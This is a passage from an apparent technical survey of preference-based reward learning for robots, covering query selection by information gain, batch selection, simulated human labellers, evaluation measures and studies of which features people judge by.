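H is entropy, which for two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 1 bit when p is one half and 0 when the answer is certain. The first term is large when the algorithm can't predict the answer. The second is large when the person would find the choice difficult even though they know their own weights. The best queries are therefore ones whose answer is obvious to the person but not to the algorithm. With M sampled weight vectors, the program computes

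(1/M) Σ_q Σ_w P(q | w) log₂( M·P(q | w) / Σ_w′ P(q | w′) )

where q runs over the possible answers. This takes about as much computation as volume removal.

The table applies both rules to four pairs, using the three candidates from the example with equal probabilities.

| Pair | ψ | Chance of A for each candidate | Volume removal, logistic | Volume removal, approximate | Information gain (bits) |
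|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | (0, 0) | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearly identical | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.52, 0.50, 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| The pair above | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.69, 0.53, 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Very different | (5, −5) | 0.99, 0.50, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.63 |

With the logistic formula, volume removal gives the useless pair the same score as the best one, and gives the pair in the example a lower score. The fifth column uses the min(1, exp(…)) approximation instead. With this approximation, identical trajectories remove nothing, because every candidate agrees with either answer, and volume removal ranks the pairs in the same order as information gain. So the proof applies to volume removal with the logistic formula, and it is worth checking which formula old code uses to choose queries before reusing it.

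In simulations with 100 random weight vectors, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal on all four tasks. Bıyık and colleagues then tested both rules on people, with 15 participants for Driver and Tosser and 12 for a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each rule, without knowing which rule produced each one. They rated the information gain questions as easier on all three tasks. On Driver and Tosser, they also saw fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart and preferred the behaviour learned from the information gain questions.

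Participants ranked plain-language descriptions of the features before answering, which may have made their answers more consistent than people's usually are. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports the same comparison with the same 30-question design, but it isn't an independent replication because largely the same researchers wrote it.

Later work still uses information gain. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) extends it to neural-network rewards. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) points out that both rules aim to reduce uncertainty about the reward's parameters. Reducing that uncertainty can waste questions, because two different weight vectors may lead to the same best trajectory.

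### Difficult questions and when to stop

The 2019 paper also lets people answer "About Equal". Its model adds a parameter δ, the smallest reward difference a person notices, and the chance of picking A becomes 1/(1 + exp(δ − w·ψ)). With δ = 1, the value used in the experiments, the model predicts that people comparing two equally good clips answer "About Equal" 46% of the time and pick each clip 27% of the time. Offering this option reduced wrong answers in simulation.

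Each question also uses resources, such as the person's time. If the experimenter can express the value of those resources in bits, the algorithm can subtract it from the information gain and stop when the result isn't positive for any remaining question. If each answer uses resources worth 0.1 bits, the pair in the example isn't worth asking about, but the very different pair is. Stopping at that point is optimal for a fixed set of possible questions, because on average a question provides less information after others have been answered. In practice, the algorithm can stop too early if its search misses a good question.

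*Beyond Labels* (2026) proposes dividing the information by the resources a question is expected to use, such as response time, instead of subtracting them, so the experimenter doesn't have to convert seconds into bits. The ratio helps to compare question formats, such as a choice between two clips and a slower ranking of five, but it doesn't by itself show when to stop asking questions.

Bıyık and colleagues also tried a cost that favours pairs in which one feature differs much more than the others, since these may be easier to interpret. But if two clips differ only in speed, a reliable person's answer shows whether they like speed, but not how much distance they would give up for it. To learn that, the algorithm has to ask about pairs in which one clip has more speed and the other has more distance.

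### Choosing ten queries at once

Building each pair from scratch is slow, and the program must also resample the weights after each answer. Participants in Palan and colleagues' user study raised concerns about the speed.

Bıyık and Sadigh avoided most of the wait by choosing queries in batches of 10. They generated 500,000 random pairs in advance and computed ψ for each. In each round, the program scored all the pairs with the current weight samples, kept the best 200 and picked 10 of those. The person answered all 10 before the next update.

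The ten highest-scoring pairs are often a poor batch because they tend to be nearly identical. Checking every possible batch is impractical, since there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 10 pairs from 200. Bıyık and Sadigh compared four shortcuts. Greedy selection takes the ten highest-scoring pairs. Medoid selection groups similar ψ vectors into ten clusters and takes the most central member of each. Boundary medoid selection does the same using only the outermost vectors. Successive elimination finds the two closest ψ vectors, drops the one with the lower score, and repeats this until ten are left.

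The 2018 paper gives these average times per query, in seconds:

| Task | One at a time | Batches of 10, successive elimination |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 79.2 | 5.5 |
| Lunar Lander | 177.4 | 4.1 |
| Mountain Car | 96.4 | 3.8 |
| Swimmer | 188.9 | 4.1 |
| Tosser | 149.3 | 3.9 |

Selecting the user study's 150 Driver queries one at a time would require over three hours of waiting, compared with about 14 minutes in batches. All four batch methods took about the same time, so making a batch varied adds almost no time.

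The comparison overstates the benefit of batching, because the batch methods chose from a preset list while the other method searched continuous controls. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge this possible bias and argue that scoring the whole list after every answer would still be slow. They are probably right, but the table doesn't separate the time saved by using a list from the time saved by batching.

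Batches usually need more queries, because the later questions in a batch can't use the earlier answers. One-at-a-time selection did learn the most per query on the artificial linear system, but on Lunar Lander and Tosser it learned less per query than the batch methods. Bıyık and Sadigh suspected that the search was getting stuck on poor trajectories. In 2024, Biyik and colleagues found the same result on the same two tasks with information gain in place of volume removal, and gave the same explanation. This suggests that the failure came more from the difficulty of searching continuous controls than from asking one question at a time.

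The 2024 paper adds a method based on determinantal point processes, which are probability distributions that favour varied sets. It measures the similarity of two queries as

S = exp(−‖ψ₁ − ψ₂‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how close two queries must be to count as similar. For two queries with equal scores, the probability of choosing both is proportional to 1 − S². This is 0.99 when S is 0.1, 0.19 when S is 0.9, and zero when the two have the same ψ. In tests with 100 random weight vectors, this method was the best on every task except Lunar Lander, where successive elimination won. One-at-a-time selection took 36 seconds per query on Driver and 69 on Lunar Lander, against about 3 for batches.

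Distance between ψ vectors is a flawed measure of how similar two questions are, because swapping the clips in a question turns ψ into −ψ, which can be far from ψ even though the question is the same. With successive elimination, an experimenter can fix this by using the smaller of the distances from ψ₁ to ψ₂ and from ψ₁ to −ψ₂.

Both papers suggest starting with small batches and making them larger later, because early answers change the posterior most.

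### How features steer the questions

Biyik and colleagues write that ψ "sufficiently characterizes the information we get from a query". This is true within the model, and it means the designer's features determine which comparisons the algorithm can select. The previous section described two Lunar Lander flights, one that leans over briefly and one that stays tilted for most of the way. If all six features match, ψ = 0 and the information gain is zero, so the algorithm will never select this pair. A person who cares about staying upright might answer 90 questions without ever comparing the two flights.

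The person still watches the whole clip, though, so the omitted quality can affect their answers to other questions. Suppose clip A in the worked example also steers jerkily, and the person picks B for that reason. The posterior becomes 0.22, 0.33 and 0.45, and the algorithm infers that this person probably cares about distance. It then chooses the next query based on that mistaken inference.

As the table of four pairs shows, information gain tends to favour large differences, so few questions test a feature with a small numerical range. Bıyık and colleagues scaled each feature to have the same variance when the robot acts at random. This is a reasonable default, but random actions may hardly change a feature that varies a lot in competent behaviour. Before collecting answers, an experimenter should check how widely each component of ψ varies among the candidate pairs.

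The environment also limits ψ. If an obstacle is always far from the robot's path, every trajectory has nearly the same obstacle feature, so comparing any pair reveals little about that feature's weight. *CRED* addresses this by choosing the environment along with the trajectories, since the same path can have different features on a map with different terrain.

An experimenter can also steer the questions toward particular features. For each feature, Merker and colleagues add a term to the preference model that can switch the feature off for a query if they assume the person won't attend to it. Information gain then favours trajectories that differ in the remaining features. A later section explains how they decide which features need questions.

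### Strange clips or realistic ones

An informative query can ask a person to compare two absurd behaviors. Katz and colleagues show a driving query that the information gain rule produced. In the first clip, the car repeatedly crashes into the other vehicle, and in the second, it leaves the road and starts driving backwards. The pair is informative because the person must weigh avoiding collisions against staying on the road.

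Katz's team wanted to learn individual driving styles, so they showed realistic clips instead. Their program picks two weight vectors from the current samples, finds a good trajectory for each, and shows the person those two trajectories. It chooses the weight vectors to maximise

p(w₁)·p(w₂) + μ‖w₁ − w₂‖

The first term favours weights that are plausible given the answers so far. The second favours weights that are far apart, so that the clips look different. With the posterior from the worked example, μ = 0 selects the two most probable candidates, (1, 0) and (0.7, 0.7), while μ = 0.1 selects (1, 0) and (0, 1). The team did not rescale the probabilities. If the probabilities include every answer so far, they shrink as answers accumulate, and a fixed μ gives distance more and more importance. Anyone reusing the formula should therefore rescale them.

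Their study compared sets of features rather than ways of choosing queries, so it doesn't show which kind of query is better. The 75 test queries also used optimised trajectories, so good predictions on them don't show that the reward ranks crashes correctly.

That matters because a planner searches over all trajectories, including ones that no driver would produce. Ordinary clips may also fail to separate two rewards. If cars in the clips leave their lane only when they swerve towards another car, it's unclear whether a person who dislikes those clips objects to leaving the lane or to getting close to the other car. A clip of a car drifting off an empty road would separate the two, even though few people drive like that.

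The main argument against absurd clips is that people may not judge them with the weights they use for normal driving. Someone who finds every crash unacceptable has no real basis for choosing between two crashes. Their answer still changes the learned collision weight, which affects how closely the car passes others in ordinary traffic.

Biyik and colleagues argue that the clips don't need to show good behaviour as long as the queries cover the feature space well. They learned accurate weights from random actions. But their simulated people never made mistakes and had rewards exactly linear in the features, so their tests couldn't address this objection about real people.

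Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three reward models that score videos of robots without hand-written features, comparing them with human judgments of real robots. The models ranked pairs of attempts correctly 72–77% of the time on picking up and placing objects, but only 52–62% of the time on using tools, where guessing gives 50%. In one video, a robot told to lift a lid without touching a bowl knocked the lid into the bowl, and all three models still gave the attempt a high reward. Tian and colleagues blame training data that consist mostly of successes, and call on the field to collect and share examples of failure.

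They tested this by adding examples of failure to one model's prompt. Written descriptions helped little or not at all. Adding videos raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding moment-by-moment scores raised it by about 10% even on the hardest ones. The evidence is suggestive, but the gain may come partly from having relevant examples of any kind. The scored examples also contained human judgments from the same benchmark, and no condition added successful examples instead.

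*RoboReward* (2026) supports the argument by training a model with and without extra synthetic failures, made by cutting successful videos short or pairing them with the wrong instruction. Without them, the model did about as well on one familiar part of the benchmark but much worse overall.

Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, went further and trained real robots with the resulting rewards. They adapted Robometer with failures from four sources: an operator guiding the arm by hand, a robot policy's own attempts, videos of people, and simulation. The average success rate over three tasks rose from 40% with the original reward to between 60% and 73.3%, depending on the source of the failures. On stacking cups, training with the original reward had reduced the robot's success rate from 45% to 5%. That reward was about half its maximum before any cup had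 moved, apparently because some cups were already stacked.

Adding more failures didn't always improve the reward model. Ten of the policy's own attempts per task improved it, but with twenty it scored worse than with none. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues note that training also lasted longer with more data, so they can't separate the effect of the extra data from that of the longer training. With five simulated examples per task, untextured images worked as well as realistic ones, but with ten, only the realistic ones helped.

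These findings apply only partly to hand-written features. A video model has to learn what a collision looks like, while the Driver features already include closeness to the other car. A weight learned from near misses therefore applies to crashes too, although the size of the penalty is right only if the reward is linear. Including failures in the comparisons matters more when a neural network supplies some of the features, as in Katz and colleagues' own method, because the network may not give sensible values for behaviour it has never seen.

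The two positions also differ less than they seem to. The failures that Tian and colleagues consider most informative are dangerous or unwanted behaviours that still look like progress, unlike a car crashing repeatedly. Thiruvenkadam's team produced such failures in simulation by changing one stage of a successful run, for example by releasing an object too early or stopping halfway. A driving researcher could similarly make the car brake late or cut in too soon, then use information gain to choose among the resulting clips.

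## Scoring a learned reward with a simulated person

A real person's true weights are unknown, so researchers can't directly measure how close the learned weights are to the true ones. They therefore usually test these methods on a simulated person, a program that answers queries using a reward the researchers already know.

Biyik and colleagues ran a typical test in 2024. For each task, they drew 100 random weight vectors, each representing one simulated person's true preferences. The program computed w·ψ for every query and always picked the better trajectory. The learning algorithm received the answers but not the weights, and the team tracked how close its average weights came to the true ones. They tested every method on the same 100 simulated people, so they could compare methods person by person. For this comparison, they used the area under the curve of score against number of queries,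 which favours methods that learn early.

This test needs no volunteers and gives exact scores, but it assumes that the simulated person and the learner share the same features. The program computes the simulated person's answers from φ alone. If no feature measures smoothness, smoothness can't affect a simulated passenger's answers, and the learner can recover that passenger's weights perfectly even though a real passenger might hate the ride. The test therefore can't reveal a missing feature, however many simulated people it includes.

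To measure how much a missing feature matters, the experimenter has to give the simulated person a feature that the learner lacks. For example, a simulated Lunar Lander judge's preferences could depend on the average tilt while the learner has only the six features from 2018. The effect of the omission would then be how much worse the held-out predictions get.

Random weights also produce simulated people with implausible preferences. Most designers know whether a sensible passenger would want more or less of each Driver feature. If each true weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, only one simulated driver in 16 has the sensible sign on all four features, and half of all simulated drivers prefer getting close to other cars. A method's average score therefore mostly reflects how well it learns implausible preferences. Drawing weights close to those learned in an earlier user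 study would be more realistic.

The simulated answers are also unusually clean. In 2018, Bıyık and Sadigh added errors only on the artificial linear system, and they used the logistic formula to generate those errors. Their learner assumed roughly the same formula, so its model of the errors was nearly correct.

### Three measures

The usual measure is the alignment score, the cosine of the angle between the true weights w and the learned weights ŵ:

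m = w·ŵ / (‖w‖ ‖ŵ‖)

The bars denote length. The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. If the person in the previous section's example cares only about speed, their first answer raised the score from 0.71 to about 0.82.

These scores can look better than they are. A score of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 26°. With four features, a direction chosen at random scores above 0.5 about one time in five, so an experimenter should plot random guessing alongside the learned results.

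Another measure is accuracy on held-out comparisons, which are queries that the experimenter keeps out of the training data. Accuracy is the share of these queries for which the learned reward is higher for the trajectory the person chose. The experimenter needs only the person's answers to compute it, so it also works with real people. However, it counts every mistake equally, whether the two trajectories were almost equally good or one of them was a crash.

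Biyik and colleagues reported the log-likelihood of held-out answers as well as alignment, because other researchers had found problems with using alignment alone. The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the learned reward gives to the person's actual answers. A correct prediction made with 95% confidence contributes −0.05, a correct one made with 51% confidence contributes −0.67, and a wrong one made with 95% confidence contributes −3.0. The log-likelihood depends on the length of ŵ as well as its direction.

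Both accuracy and log-likelihood depend on which comparisons the experimenter holds out, and a planner may choose a trajectory unlike any in the test set. Fluri et al. (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, proved that a low enough expected test error guarantees low regret, meaning that the optimised behaviour gives up little true reward. But they showed that for any fixed error level, some realistic data distributions allow high regret. Tien, He and colleagues (2023) observed in practice that learned rewards with high accuracy can lead to bad behaviour, as a later section describes.

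For the third measure, the experimenter trains an agent on the learned reward and scores its behaviour with the true reward. This is closest to what users care about, but a low score may come from a failure in training the agent rather than from a bad learned reward. It also covers only the trained agent's behaviour in one environment.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference learning, compares an agent trained on the learned reward with one trained directly on the true reward. It divides the true reward the first agent earns by the true reward the second earns. This ratio is easy to read, but it changes when a constant is added to the reward. If the two agents earn 50 and 100 over 100 steps, the ratio is 0.5. Adding 1 to the reward at every step makes the totals 150 and 200 and the ratio 0.75, although the behaviour and the preferences are the same. Subtracting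 a random agent's reward from both totals before dividing would avoid this. For its two robot-arm tasks, *B-Pref* reports the success rate instead.

### Two cases where alignment misleads

A learned reward can rank every trajectory correctly even when its alignment score is only 0.6. Suppose the two features are average speed and distance travelled, all runs last the same time, and the features are scaled so that both have the same value x. If the true weights are (1, 0) and the learned weights are (0.6, 0.8), the true reward is x and the learned reward is 1.4x, so both rewards rank the trajectories in the same order.

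The comparisons can reveal only the sum of the two weights, so a learner that starts by treating all directions as equally likely will end up with equal weights. Its score will stay at 0.71 even after a thousand queries.

The low score is a reason for caution in other environments. If the experimenter later lets runs vary in length, a slow car can travel further than a fast one, and the learned reward will favour distance over speed.

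Suppose the first feature is how much of a task a robot arm completes, from 0 to 1, and the second is the length of its path, from 0 to 100 cm. The person cares only about the first. Learned weights of (0.995, −0.1) give an alignment score of 0.995. But if finishing the task takes a 40 cm path, the learned reward for finishing is 0.995 − 0.1 × 40 = −3.005. The reward for staying still is 0, so a robot that maximises the learned reward won't move.

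The table compares the measures for the two cases. Its entries for the second case are based on the assumption that the features vary independently and evenly over their ranges in the test trajectories.

| Measure | Learned (0.6, 0.8), features always agree | Learned (0.995, −0.1), very different ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment score | 0.6 | 0.995 |
| Accuracy on random pairs | 100% | About 53% |
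| Behaviour selected | The best one | The best one if the task needs a path under about 10 cm, otherwise staying still |

The last entry shows that testing behaviour in a single environment isn't enough either. If an experimenter tests the arm only on nearby targets, it will behave perfectly even with a reward that ranks random pairs little better than chance.

The score in the second case also depends on the units. Measuring the path in metres changes the learned weights to (0.995, −10) without changing the reward of any trajectory, and the alignment score falls from 0.995 to 0.10. Dividing each feature by its spread over realistic trajectories before computing the score would remove the dependence on units, but not the problem in the first case.

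The correlation between the true and learned rewards over a large sample of trajectories is a simple measure that handles both cases. It is 1 in the first case and 0.10 in the second. The sample should come from the environment where the robot will work, since the correlation can be different elsewhere.

In *Do We Use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2022) reviewed the measures used in human-robot interaction research and sorted most of them into two classes. They used a worst-case analysis and several examples to show that both classes can fail to indicate how good the robot's behaviour is.

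Some measures compare two reward functions without training an agent. They are unaffected by reward shaping, which changes the reward at individual steps without changing which behaviour is best. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* introduces a measure that uses an approximate model of the environment to remove the effect of shaping, and evaluates the rewards only near the situations they were trained on. In simulated physical tasks, this measure predicted the later performance of trained agents much better than earlier measures did.

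### Aiming for the same behaviour instead of the same weights

If matching the weights is the wrong goal for scoring, queries shouldn't be chosen for that goal either. Choosing queries by information gain treats every weight as equally important, even one that affects only a few trajectories. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) instead choose the query whose answer is expected to leave a set of plausible rewards that lead to the most similar behaviour.

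The experimenter first chooses a function f(w, w′) that measures how similar the effects of two weight vectors are. For each possible answer q, the method then estimates the average similarity of two vectors drawn from the updated posterior. It can do this with samples from the current posterior, so it needn't sample again for every candidate query:

Σ_q E[P(q | w) P(q | w′) f(w, w′)] / E[P(q | w)]

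Suppose f is 1 when two rewards rank all trajectories in the same order, and speed and distance always agree where the robot will work. Then f is 1 for every pair of the three candidates from the previous section (only speed, only distance, or both equally). Every query gets a score of 1, so there is no reason to ask any of them. Information gain would still give higher scores to queries that separate the three candidates.

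Ellis's team tried three versions of f. The first measures how well each reward predicts the query answers implied by the other. The second uses EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores shaping. The third turns each reward into a list of probabilities, exp(R(ξ)) divided by its total over a fixed set of trajectories, and measures the distance between the lists. For the first and third, the trajectories used for comparison should come from the environment where the robot will use the reward, even if people answer queries in a different one.

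They tested this on three kinds of transfer:

| Test | Where the queries came from | Where they scored the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 15 independent, normally distributed features | The same, except that ten features are always very close to −1 or 1 |
| Feeding a patient | A simulated Sawyer arm holding a spoon | A simulated Jaco arm |
| Writing quality | Reddit comments on veterinary questions | Reddit comments on philosophy questions |

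The feeding task had a nonlinear reward, the negative distance from the spoon to a goal position that the learner had to find. The writing task had a linear reward over measures of tone, readability and relevance. In all three tests, every version tried beat information gain on every measure used, by up to 85%.

The writing test is an example of the first case above. Several of its features are readability formulas with similar inputs, such as sentence length. Working out each formula's weight takes many questions and would hardly change which comment scores higher.

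The results support the argument but leave some gaps. In the synthetic test, the ten altered features keep the same average and almost the same variance, so the test doesn't cover a change of scale like the one in the second case. The measures were also the functions the method optimized, although each version usually beat information gain on the measures the other versions optimized. None of the measures was the true reward of a robot's behaviour. The "views on writing quality" were 50 random weight vectors, so the experiment doesn't show that the method transfers a real reader's taste from one forum to another.

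### Simulated people who make mistakes

Lee's team wanted to know whether methods that work with perfect answers also work with less reliable ones. In B-Pref, the true reward is the one built into the task, such as making a simulated four-legged robot walk. The learner is a neural network without hand-written features. The simulated person, which the team calls a teacher, compares two segments by partial return, the sum of the rewards in each. A later section discusses whether real people judge segments this way.

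Lee's team changed one thing at a time about a perfect teacher:

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the segment with the higher partial return |
| Stoc | Picks at random, with the probabilities from the logistic formula |
| Mistake | Gives the oracle's answer but reverses it 10% of the time |
| Skip | Discards the query if both partial returns are below a threshold |
| Equal | Calls the segments equal if their partial returns differ by less than a threshold |
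| Myopic | Gives less weight to earlier steps, multiplying by 0.9 for each step back from the end |

The myopic teacher represents somebody who mostly remembers the end of a clip. In a 50-step segment, the last ten steps get about 65% of the total weight.

The threshold for calling segments equal can move during training. *RIME* (2024), a later method for learning from unreliable answers, gives the formula

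δ = (H/T) × R_avg × 0.1

where H is the segment length, T is the length of a full run and R_avg is the agent's current average return. With 50-step segments, 1,000-step runs and an average return of 400, segments count as equal if they differ by less than 2. The teacher becomes less fussy about small differences as the agent improves.

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, an updated version of the Christiano team's method and a newer one called PEBBLE. Both did fairly well with the oracle, equal and skip teachers, but often did badly with the mistake and stoc teachers. On the four-legged robot, the equal and skip teachers were more useful than the oracle, perhaps because forcing a choice between two nearly identical segments teaches the learner a distinction that hardly matters.

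The logistic formula shows why mistakes do damage. If one segment's partial return is higher by 10, the formula gives a wrong answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The mistake teacher answers wrongly 10% of the time, so the learner has to distort its reward to explain those answers. Christiano's team limited this problem in 2017 by allowing for random answers, but the preference formula in B-Pref has no such allowance.

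The stoc teacher uses the logistic formula, so its error rate depends on the units of the reward. To account for this, Ellis and colleagues adjusted the formula until about 95% of the simulated answers agreed with the true reward. Experiments are much easier to compare when researchers report that percentage instead of the formula's setting.

B-Pref improved on testing only with perfect answers. But only its myopic teacher misjudges segments consistently, like the driver who mistook collisions for near misses. Lee's team also didn't combine the errors or estimate their rates from people, so experimenters can't use the benchmark to determine which teacher is most like a real participant.

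### Simulated people who want different things

All the B-Pref teachers share one true reward for each task. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead scripted 30 users with different priorities. For two of their four simulated walking robots, the users judge stable posture, consistent direction and keeping to a target speed. For the other two, they judge energy use, stable posture and a regular gait. Each of these descriptors lies between 0 and 1, and each user has three non-negative weights that add up to 1. Users label one segment at a time, as good if its weighted score is above 0.5 and as bad otherwise.

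Suppose a segment scores 0.8 for posture, 0.4 for direction and 0.2 for speed. A user who weights these features 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives the segment 0.62 and calls it good, while a user who weights them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 gives it 0.32 and calls it bad. Neither user has made a mistake, but a learner that pools their labels will treat the disagreement as noise.

Kim's team designed PREC for this situation. It sorts users into a few groups while learning one reward for each group, then trains one policy (a rule for choosing actions) per group. The learner receives states and actions but not the three descriptors behind the users' answers, whereas the usual test gives the learner such features. PREC still grouped users better on average than two methods that had the descriptors, probably because those methods first had to estimate each user's preferences separately from only 50 labels.

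Kim and colleagues scored each policy with the preferences of the users it served. They reported the average over all users, the average over the worst-off 30%, and the geometric mean, which falls sharply if anyone does very badly. The last two measures are useful because the overall average can be high even when a minority gets a robot it dislikes. With three or five groups and error-free labels, PREC beat the alternatives, including training a separate policy for each user, on all three measures in every task.

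They then added errors adapted from B-Pref, choosing one of the five types at random for each label. The milder setting changed 16% of labels and the stronger one 28%, and the advantage largely remained. The random-choice type produces many more errors here than you'd expect from its setting, because a user's score can't be more than 0.5 away from the threshold. With the same setting as B-Pref's stoc teacher, even a perfect segment is labeled "good" only 62% of the time.

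The scripted users differ only in how they weigh the same three descriptors. They all have the same threshold, so none is stricter than another, and none responds to anything else, such as noise. Kim's team leave real people and physical robots to future work.

### Language models as judges

A language model can also answer the queries, and the experimenter can tell it in writing which factors to judge. *MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to compare movements of a simulated four-legged robot. The model received numbers from six moments in each trajectory and judged velocity tracking, stability and smoothness separately. A neural network then learned a score for each factor.

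To check the answers, they compared them with a reward that an expert had written, using 100 pairs of trajectories:

| How they asked | Overall | Velocity | Stability | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one overall answer | 63% | – | – | – |
| One prompt, three separate answers | – | 67% | 67% | 98% |
| Three prompts, majority of several answers | – | 88% | 76% | 98% |

Asking about one factor at a time seems to help, at least for velocity. The rise for stability could be partly chance, since there were only 100 pairs. The overall column isn't directly comparable with the others, because the model had to match the whole expert reward in that column and only one part of it in the others. Smoothness was probably easy because the prompt already included the total change in the robot's commands, so the model had little to do but compare two numbers.

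Much of the task-specific reward engineering has moved into the prompts, although Chen and colleagues describe their approach as removing the need for it. They specify a body height of 0.34 m, make forward and sideways speed count three times as much as turning, and choose which measurements the model receives. These are hand-written features, expressed in words instead of formulas, and they need the same checks. In the full velocity prompt, they ask the model to slightly prefer very small errors to perfect tracking, which is probably a mistake.

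They also set the weights of the three factors by hand, at 1.5, 1.0 and 0.1 on flat and wavy ground, and raised the third to 0.25 on stairs and obstacles. The model's answers therefore determine what counts as stable or smooth, but not how much stability matters compared with speed, which the methods in the previous section are designed to find.

The trained robots followed speed commands as well as or better than robots trained on the expert reward. This is good evidence that the labels are useful for training, but weaker evidence that they resemble human preferences, because the team compared them with an expert's formula rather than people's answers.

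Taking the majority of several answers from the model removes only errors that vary between attempts. If the model consistently gets a factor wrong, more votes will repeat the error. Chen's team found that one answer per comparison led to almost the same final performance as several, and that going beyond three made no noticeable difference. An experimenter who wants to use such a model in place of participants should first give the same pairs to some real people and check where and how often the answers differ.

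## Finding out which features people use

Simulated people judge trajectories by whatever features a researcher programs them to use. A researcher can infer which features real people use from their choices or ask them directly, and the two methods can give different answers.

### What choices reveal

Bıyık and Sadigh compared the weights learned from ten people's answers to 150 queries per task on Driver and Tosser. On Driver, eight people had nearly the same weights. The other two were the drivers described earlier, who tolerated collisions for different reasons. Their posteriors were also wider, meaning their weights were less certain than the other eight people's.

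On Tosser, the weights fell into four groups. Three people wanted the red basket, while a second group preferred a long miss to landing in it. A third group wanted the green basket but thought the red one was better than a miss. The remaining people had much the same priorities as the third group, but their weights were far less certain because they didn't know how to judge throws that landed between the baskets.

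Drivers may agree because they want the same things, or because four coarse features can't capture how they differ. The number of features alone doesn't explain the agreement. Tosser also has four features, and it used the same number of queries as the driving task, chosen by the same method, yet people's weights clearly differed. Four weights are enough to reveal a disagreement if the features vary with whatever people disagree about.

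The four Driver features might not cover everything passengers care about. Suppose one passenger prefers the left lane and another prefers the right, and both want to stay on the road and avoid collisions. None of the features distinguishes the lanes, so each passenger's lane preference acts like noise in their answers. Unless lane happens to correlate with one of the features, the algorithm will learn similar weights for both passengers and be less certain of those weights.

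The near-agreement is therefore evidence about broad priorities, such as staying on the road, and says little about driving style.

A direct test would use pairs of clips that have nearly equal values on all four features but differ visibly, for example in lane. Everyone would answer the same pairs, and some pairs would appear twice. If people give the same answer both times but disagree with one another, they are responding to something the features omit. If their own answers change, the visible difference probably doesn't matter much to them. The experimenter has to add these pairs by hand, because selecting pairs by information gain would never include them.

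### What people say they look at

Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, interviewed 12 people about how they compare videos of a robot arm moving cans from a table to a set of bins. Most knew little about robotics. Each person compared 36 pairs, then watched a recording of their own session and explained what they had been thinking. The researchers sorted the answers into three criteria:

| Criterion | Features |
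|---|---|
| Safety | Collisions, distances between objects, contact force |
| Efficiency | Speed, path length, time, power use |
| Task quality | Smoothness of speed, smoothness of path, orientation, grasp position |

All 12 participants named safety or efficiency as their top priority. Task quality came up less often as a criterion, but when participants talked through their choices, six mentioned smoothness and five mentioned how the robot approached the grasp. An experimenter who only asks people to list their priorities could miss features that affect many of their choices.

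The interviewers first asked people for their own criteria, then showed them others from the research literature, so the list isn't purely spontaneous. Contact force and power use aren't visible in a video, so they can't have directly affected the 36 choices. Participants said they would consider both if they had the information.

Here is how four of the hand-written feature sets from earlier sections compare with the list. "Coffee" is Merker and colleagues' coffee-carrying task.

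| What labellers mentioned | Driver, four features | Lunar Lander, six features | Fetch Reach, three features | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Only as closeness | No | Only as closeness | Only as closeness |
| Distances | To the other car | To the pad | To target, table and box | To laptop, person and table |
| Speed or time | Speed | Final vertical speed, flight duration | Indirectly, through average distance to the target | No |
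| Path length | No | Yes | No | No |
| Smoothness | No | Partly, through total rotation | No | No |
| Orientation | Heading | Final angle | No | Tilt of the cup |

Designers have covered distances well but smoothness poorly. None of the four sets records collisions separately from closeness, though people presumably don't see a robot bumping into something as just a slightly smaller distance. The banana-shelving features are closer to the labellers' list because they include speed, grasp and whether anything fell. People may notice different things about cars or spacecraft than about cans, so the table is more useful as a checklist than as a way to judge the older tasks.

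The interviews also cast doubt on the weighted sum, because most participants considered their criteria in a hierarchy. Suppose someone always prefers fewer collisions and uses time only to break ties. If runs can differ by up to 8 seconds, a linear reward reproduces this ordering only when one collision counts for more than 8 seconds. If the weight vector has length 1, the weight on time is then at most 0.12 per second. When two runs have the same number of collisions and one is a second faster, the logistic formula gives the faster run at most a 53% chance of being chosen, although this person would choose it every time.

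People's criteria also changed while they worked. One participant thought at first that the robot must never knock the can over, because it wouldn't be able to pick it up again. After watching the robot knock a can down and then grasp it, this person cared less about collisions. Others couldn't decide how much path length should matter, because they didn't know what counted as a long path for this robot. One participant missed a small collision between the can and the table.

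Lyu and colleagues built a labelling system to deal with these problems. It starts with pairs that differ a lot, so people see the range of behaviour early. Buttons let people jump to moments such as a collision or the release of the can, and a chart shows the feature on which each run is most unusual. About every ten pairs, the system repeats an earlier question to check whether people answer consistently.

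In a study with 42 people who each labelled 105 pairs, those using the system gave more consistent answers than those using an ordinary interface. They took longer, but their mental workload didn't rise significantly. The charts may account for part of the gain in consistency, because people who judge by the highlighted number will tend to answer consistently. Highlighting a number is useful if it measures something the person cares about, but it also lets the designer's choice of features influence the answers. Repeated questions don't have this drawback, and any preference study could include some.

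### Judgements that depend on order

In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2024) studied respectfulness, a vaguer quality than safety or speed. They asked 21 people whether an agent on a small grid was behaving respectfully. The grid contained four orchards, each belonging to a different agent, with apples to pick and garbage to clear. Participants explained their judgements to a chat system and then labelled 50 recordings.

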